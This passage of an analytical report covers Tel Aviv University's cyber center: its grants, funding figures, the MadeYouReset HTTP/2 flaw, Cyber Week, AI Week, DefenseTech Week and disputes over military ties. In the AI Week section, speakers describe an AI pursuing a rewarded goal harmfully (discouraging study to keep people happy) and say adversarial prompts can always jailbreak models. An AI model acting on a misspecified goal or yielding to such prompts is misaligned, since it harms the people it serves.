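The list of winners has changed since the Center announced it. In April 2026 the results page listed Sharif and Bremler-Barr with a project called "Securing the Future of AI in Healthcare", which matches the work on clinical AI systems in the *2025 Impact Report*. A later version lists the fingerprinting project instead. The two researchers may have changed their plans, or the Center may have corrected an error.

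None of the six projects had a paper on the Center's publication lists by early May 2026, but the grants were only about a year old, so little can be concluded from this. The lists had also shrunk, from 33 works for 2019 to three for 2024, two for 2025 and two for the first months of 2026. Of these recent works, the closest to AI security was a 2026 paper on PhishSieve, a system for detecting phishing, in which criminals use fake websites or messages to steal passwords.

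The actual drop is probably smaller. The 2019 list was a generous count of cyber research, since it includes papers on cancer genetics and on the Russian Orthodox Church's role in nuclear command. The recent lists are incomplete. The 2025 list, for example, omits a paper on phishing detection at USENIX Security 2025, a leading conference, that the Center's impact report highlights.

Tel Aviv researchers have published other work on AI security, but the cyber center did not necessarily fund it. *GASLITEing the Retrieval* (2024) examines weaknesses in search systems that use AI to match a question with documents of similar meaning. Its acknowledgments list Len Blavatnik, his family foundation and the university's Center for AI and Data Science, but not the cyber center, whose grant rules require an acknowledgment. The Blavatnik name on a paper alone does not show that the cyber center funded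 it.

### Research with industry

The Center's best-known recent result came from joint research with Imperva, a company that protects websites from attack. Imperva wanted an academic partner to investigate a flaw in HTTP/2, a protocol browsers and servers use to exchange web pages. The flaw, called MadeYouReset, lets an attacker send faulty messages that make a server cancel requests. The server may keep working on the canceled requests, so a flood of them can overload it.

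According to the Center, the flaw affected more than 100 vendors and potentially billions of users. The researchers reported it through US CERT, an American government body that coordinates responses to security problems, so that vendors could prepare before attackers learned of it. This work was in conventional network security, and it probably had more immediate practical value than anything the Center has published on AI.

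### How much the Center has spent

The Center has published two very different totals for its research funding. On an earlier version of its *About Us* page, it reported $8 million for 95 projects, an average of about $84,000 each. At the 2014 exchange rate, that average is about NIS 300,000, slightly more than the maximum for a single investigator for one year. In the 2026 version, the Center says it has awarded "tens of millions of dollars", which would mean at least $20 million.

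The six grants of 2025 bring the earlier total of 95 projects to 101, which is consistent with the impact report's figure of more than 100. The database has slightly fewer entries, and at least one appears to be a duplicate.

New grants can hardly explain the difference in funding. If the $8 million figure was up to date in 2025, the six new projects would have had to cost at least $12 million, or $2 million each. Even the highest limit from the early rounds, NIS 1.2 million a year for four years, comes to well under $2 million. Another version of the page gives the total as "dozens of millions of US$" but lists the same 196 researchers and 220 graduate students as the $8 million version.

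The lower figure may have been out of date, however. The page that gives it also cites attendance at Cyber Week in June 2018, so the Center may have calculated the total around then and left it unchanged for years. The newer figure may instead include commissioned research or grants from outside bodies. A confusion of currencies could also explain the difference, since $8 million was close to NIS 30 million at the 2014 exchange rate.

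The $8 million figure is the better one for now, because it comes with a project count and gives a believable average per project. It is best treated as a minimum. The Center could settle the question by publishing the amount and date of each grant.

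## Running Cyber Week and the conferences beside it

Cyber Week is an annual four-day cyber security conference at Tel Aviv University. It includes talks, workshops, competitions and closed meetings for officials and executives. The Center, the Workshop and the university hold it jointly with the National Cyber Directorate and the Foreign Ministry, according to Tel Aviv University's *Cyber Week* page. The Center and the Workshop also run two newer conferences, AI Week and DefenseTech Week.

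Heads of the Directorate use these events to warn the public about new threats, and trade officials use them to find buyers for Israeli technology. DefenseTech Week, which the Defense Ministry helps organize, has drawn the university further into a dispute over its military ties.

### Who comes and what the partners get

Academics are a small minority at Cyber Week. Tel Aviv University's *Cyber Week 2025 Conference Report & Highlights* breaks down the audience by sector:

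| Sector | Share of attendees, December 2025 |
|---|---|
| High-tech | 38% |
| Government | 18% |
| Investment | 14% |
| Military | 12% |
| Finance | 12% |
| Academia | 6% |

This audience is valuable to sponsors because about 15% of attendees were chief information officers, technology officers or heads of information security, who decide which security products an organization buys. Sponsorship packages range from bronze to diamond. According to the report, sponsors can write to the Center for early-bird prices, so the Center evidently sells the packages itself.

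The state partners have different reasons to take part. Private companies run many of the systems the Directorate has to protect, and Cyber Week brings their managers together. The Foreign Ministry can invite foreign officials to see an industry in which Israel is strong. In 2025 the Israel Export Institute, the city of Tel Aviv and the government's Foreign Trade Administration also helped. The university gets publicity and contacts. *Two weeks of Life-Changing, Life-Saving Tech* (2025), its account of that December's conferences, mentions "countless lucrative professional connections".

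### From one conference to three

The organizers called the 2025 event the 15th year of Cyber Week, which puts the first in 2011, when the government adopted its cyber policy. By 2014 the conference was important enough for Netanyahu to dedicate the Center there. The organizers postponed the 2020 event to June 2021 and billed it as a tenth anniversary, according to Tel Aviv University's *Cyber Week 2020 Update* (2020).

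Ben-Israel and Matania previewed their AI plan at the first AI Week, in 2019. By 2024 AI Week ran alongside Cyber Week, and the two shared an exhibition of startups. Tel Aviv University's *Cyber Week & AI Week 2025* (2025), a brochure for that summer's events, advertised "one week, two conferences", with the main cyber session on Tuesday and the main AI session on Wednesday.

The military conference was the last to start. In December 2024 the university and MAFAT held a two-day DefenseTech Summit, which Tel Aviv University (2024) described as the first of its kind. It returned a year later as DefenseTech Week.

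| Conference | First held | Main state partners | Attendance, December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber Week | 2011 | National Cyber Directorate, Foreign Ministry | 4,500 |
| AI Week | 2019 | Israel Innovation Authority | About 2,000 |
| DefenseTech Week | 2025 | MAFAT and the Defense Ministry | 2,000 |

AI Week's attendance of about 2,000 is an estimate, made by subtracting attendance at the other two conferences from the university's combined figure of 8,500.

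### Attendance and changes of date

Cyber Week has shrunk since 2023, when it drew a reported 11,000 people. The joint Cyber Week and AI Week of 2024 drew about 7,000. Cyber Week alone drew 4,500 in December 2025. Adding the estimate for AI Week gives about 6,500, only slightly below the 2024 total. Most of the decline therefore came between 2023 and 2024, after the war that began in October 2023 made travel to Israel harder.

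All of these numbers ultimately come from organizers, who have an interest in reporting large ones, and it is unclear whether they count registrations or attendance. The publicity has also used outdated counts. The *Cyber Week* page still advertised the November 2026 event with "more than 11,000 attendees from over 100 countries", a number that Help Net Security's *Cyber Week 2026* listing repeated. The page gives no total for 2026 itself. The 2025 report would have been a better guide for a company deciding whether to sponsor the event.

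About 3,000 people attended DefenseTech Week in December 2026, 50% more than the year before, according to Israel National News' *Defense chief* (2026).

The organizers moved the 2025 Cyber Week from June to December because of the 12-day war with Iran, according to JNS's *CyberWeek 2025 highlights Israel's role in global cybersecurity* (2025). An earlier version of the *Cyber Week* page listed the next one for June 22–25, 2026, but the later version lists November 9–12 without explaining the change. Security is the most likely reason, given the 2025 postponement, but the organizers may have had others.

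### The foreign delegations of 2026

About 150 representatives of foreign companies, investment funds and government bodies came to the November 2026 event in 15 official delegations. NEWSru.co.il's *Delegations from 15 Countries Arrive in Israel* (2026) reported that the Foreign Ministry and the Economy Ministry's Foreign Trade Administration organized the visits. The delegations came from countries including the United States, Germany, Spain, Kenya, India, South Korea and Vietnam. The guests included investors from Texas, 14 heads of information security at American companies, and OECD officials who work on science and technology policy.

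Besides lectures, the visitors' program included a tour of Israel's quantum computing center and meetings with the Israel Innovation Authority and the National AI Directorate. Its stated purpose was to develop international cooperation in technology and increase exports of Israeli products. Recruitment had started almost a year earlier, when an Israeli trade office in Australia advertised an official delegation for the original June dates. Its notice, *Israel Cyber Week and AI Week 2026* (2025), offered business and government leaders a chance to establish "key bilateral cybersecurity relationships".

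About 1,500 people, a third of those at Cyber Week 2025, came from abroad, and the delegations were probably a small part of that group. But the delegates included people who could sign contracts or invest, which matters more to a trade ministry than how many people attend.

### What speakers said about AI security

Gabi Portnoy, then head of the National Cyber Directorate, was fairly hopeful about AI when he spoke at AI Week in June 2024. Cyberattacks on Israel had tripled since October 7, 2023, but he argued that AI could "help close the gap between attackers and defenders" by producing insights faster and recognizing new variants of known threats. Tel Aviv University's *Standing Still Is Not an Option When It Comes to AI* (2024) summarizes the work ahead as defending against attacks that use AI, protecting AI systems from manipulation, and combining efforts to detect and limit threats.

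The Directorate also had the goal of creating a national laboratory for AI resilience, where developers could test and improve their models before putting them into use. It could have made a practical start on the update to the Directorate's defense doctrine for intelligent systems requested in the 2020 plan. The university's account gives no budget or opening date for the laboratory.

At the same conference, Amnon Shashua, chief executive of the driver-assistance company Mobileye, discussed alignment and explained how an AI might pursue a well-meant goal in a harmful way. In his example, a system rewarded for making people happy might discourage them from studying because it had concluded that less intelligent people were happier. He was also pessimistic about jailbreaks: "There will always be a long-enough adversarial prompt that will trick it". He therefore recommended limiting the length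 of conversations with AI systems and developing reliable ways to check what the systems produce. Limiting length would make some attacks harder, but it would do little about a system that had learned the wrong goal.

The mood was darker by December 2025, when Portnoy's successor, Yossi Karadi, described what he called "the first cyber war" and revealed some of Israel's defensive activity over the previous six months. He warned, according to Ynet's *One click can bring down a country*, that attackers could cripple a country without tanks or fighter jets by striking its power, water, traffic lights and hospitals. AI came up elsewhere on the program, during a full day on protecting public debate from disinformation.

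AI was central to Karadi's speech on November 10, 2026, in which he warned of Iran's efforts to use it for cyberattacks. He said attackers have an advantage because they need only one model and one target, and can choose when to strike. Defenders, he said, have to protect many organizations around the clock against attacks that use many different models, while complying with regulations.

Karadi also argued that a country could lose a cyber conflict without suffering a single decisive attack, because damage accumulates when attacks come faster than the country can recover. Yoni Kempinski's *Not Only Nuclear Weapons* (2026) quotes him as saying that the race is now about who acts faster, as well as who attacks or defends better. A government that accepts this argument should spend more on backups, spare equipment and repair teams, even if the same money could prevent a few more attacks.

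At the end of the speech, Karadi brought out Roberta, a humanoid robot from Professor Yuval Elovici's laboratory. He asked the audience to imagine a cyberattack or software update making a million robots from one manufacturer, working in dozens of countries, perform the same dangerous action at once. He then asked whether people are still in control when a machine acts in the physical world.

Karadi's example is useful because it covers more than hacking, and so goes further than the 2020 plan, which focuses on hostile actors. If one robot fails, a hospital can usually use another. But if every robot runs the same software, a faulty update from the manufacturer could disable them all at once, leaving the hospital with no replacement even though nobody attacked it.

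The speeches contained more warnings than decisions. The 2024 laboratory comes closest to a policy announcement on AI security, and neither Kempinski nor The Yeshiva World reported any new policy, agreement or guidance in Karadi's 2026 speech. Officials may have decided more in private, since the 2025 program alone included several closed sessions for policymakers. The public evidence suggests that the Directorate has made its policy outside the conferences.

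### DefenseTech Week and its critics

DefenseTech Week 2026, led by MAFAT and the Workshop, opened on December 2. It included sessions on "Autonomous Systems and AI-Driven Warfare", robotic combat vehicles and drones. Ben-Israel spoke, as did Danny Gold, who now holds Ben-Israel's old job as head of MAFAT. The chief executives of two arms manufacturers also spoke, including that of Israel Aerospace Industries, on whose board Ben-Israel once sat.

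Amir Baram, the Defense Ministry's director general, said in the opening session that the ministry was changing its industrial policy to bring in more defense companies, increase competition and speed up purchasing. He said Israel had used up many of its "technological surprises" in three years of war and now had to develop new ones and decide which to share with its partners. He promised investment in space, in the sea and underground, with an emphasis on autonomous systems. The Jerusalem Post's *Baram predicts robots will lead all wars, Israel eyes space, autonomous weapons* reported his prediction that robots could lead all wars within a decade.

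Two days after the opening, *+972 Magazine*, an outlet critical of Israel's treatment of Palestinians, published an attack on the university by Nissi Peli. In *Tel Aviv University bemoans boycotts — without reckoning with its complicity*, Peli (2026) argued that the university's ties to the arms industry are not politically neutral, because the industry's products have long been used in the "surveillance, repression, expulsion, and mass killing of Palestinians". Peli added that by cultivating these ties, the university shows which uses of science it considers desirable. Peli also objected to the university's choice of vice president for industry relations, Hagai Itkin, a former head of technology at the Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence agency.

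The conference's own publicity gives the critics some support. Tel Aviv University's *DefenseTech Week*, a report on the 2025 event, reprints press headlines about it, including one that calls Israel's latest military technology "Tested in Gaza, Wanted by the West". Buyers see this as a recommendation because equipment that has worked in combat is less risky, but to the critics it means that Palestinian deaths have become a selling point.

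The dispute had already divided the campus that summer. On July 16, 2026, Gold addressed the university's doctoral graduation and showed footage of Israeli airstrikes in Tehran. Some of the audience booed, and several graduates and relatives walked out, including Jad Ka'dan, one of 17 Palestinian students who received doctorates from the university that year. Rapoport and Porath (2026) reported in *How Tel Aviv University serves Israel's security state* that faculty members connected with the group Academia for Equality then circulated a letter calling the speech "yet another step in the growing militarization of our university".

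The university's president, Ariel Porat, and rector, Noga Kronfeld-Schor, apologized for the speech and called inviting Gold a mistake, because the presentation had distressed children, bereaved families and traumatized soldiers. They rejected the wider allegation of militarization as "a lie and a fabrication" that helped people who wanted to boycott Israeli universities. Rapoport and Porath answered that the university had increasingly accommodated the security services, including by helping the Shin Bet, the domestic security agency, recruit students.

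### The academic boycott

Supporters of an academic boycott want foreign universities to cut their links with Israeli ones. The BDS movement, which campaigns for boycotts, divestment and sanctions against Israel, accuses Tel Aviv University of serving the occupation "on every level", from weapons research to legal defense against war crimes accusations. Its examples in *Academia, Weapons and Occupation* include a campus job fair where the arms companies Rafael and Elbit Systems recruited students alongside Apple and Amazon.

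Dozens of universities in countries including Spain, the Netherlands, Belgium and Ireland had joined the boycott campaign by November 2026, according to *Academic boycotts target sector most supportive of Palestinian rights, Israeli professors warn* (Harpin, 2026). Israeli professors in the article argue that a boycott punishes the part of Israeli society most likely to agree with its aims.

Boycotts of a whole university also affect people who have nothing to do with weapons. Middle East Eye reported that a union branch at the University of Westminster in London condemned two academics for speaking at a Tel Aviv conference on democracy and authoritarianism. The branch cited Tel Aviv University's close ties with the military. Both academics defended their decision and rejected the idea that they should boycott Israeli universities.

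Tel Aviv University's fullest reply is an undated document, *A Direct Response to Boycott Criticisms*. In it, the university accepts that its researchers work with the defense industry and compares this with Stanford's technology program for defense and MIT's work with the Pentagon on AI. It calls defense research "a sad reflection that we are in an increasingly unstable global landscape" and says most of the engineering faculty's work is in areas such as clean water, energy and medicine. One engineer has worked with Gazans on sewage treatment.

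The university also denies that it speaks for the state. It points out that its president promised to disobey a proposed law against displaying the Palestinian Authority's flag on campus, and that its leaders opposed the government's plan to weaken the courts. An earlier open letter, *Setting the record straight*, states that the university has never punished a student or employee for expressing pro-Palestinian views. The letter argues that boycotts hold back research and can punish institutions that are trying to do good.

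These are good answers to the charge that the university is a government mouthpiece, but they are less effective on the Center and the Workshop, which the *Direct Response* does not discuss. The document defends the university's link to another security institute, INSS, on the grounds that INSS is independent and its researchers are not university faculty. That defense does not apply to the Center and the Workshop, which belong to the university and are headed by a professor emeritus. The university's claim to "full academic independence from both the Israeli government and the military" is also hard to reconcile with the Center's early rules, under which a committee that included government representatives approved research grants.

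At DefenseTech Week on December 3, President Isaac Herzog said Israel develops advanced arms because it values life and is committed to protecting it, not because it glorifies war, according to DEF's *Estamos decididos a protegernos*. The Jerusalem Post's *Isaac Herzog* quoted him as saying that Israeli innovation "has saved countless lives" and that the country must stay at the forefront of AI and autonomous systems to survive. He said the technology also protects Israel's partners, above all the United States.

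Herzog and the critics are largely talking about different people. An interceptor that stops a rocket over Tel Aviv saves lives, but that does not settle whether the army has used other systems lawfully in Gaza. The critics still have to explain how a country under rocket fire should defend itself if its engineers refuse to help. Both sides' arguments are stronger when they address a particular weapon and its use rather than "military ties" in general.

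### Do the ties bias policy advice?

The moral objection to the Center's work for the military is separate from the question of whether its advice is good. Someone who thinks that work is wrong could still find the Center's policy papers accurate, and someone with no objection to weapons research could worry that the Center is too close to its partners to judge them fairly.

The Center needs the Directorate and the Defense Ministry as partners for its conferences, so it has an incentive not to embarrass them. It also sells sponsorships, and new rules on AI security may make some sponsors' products more expensive. The 2020 plan's preference for light regulation would suit such sponsors.

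An incentive does not prove bias, though, because many governments and economists with no connection to the arms industry also prefer light regulation of new technologies. Close contact with the military can also improve advice, because people who deal with attacks every day know things that an outside academic does not. A better test of bias would be whether the Center has publicly criticized a partner or recommended a rule that its sponsors opposed.
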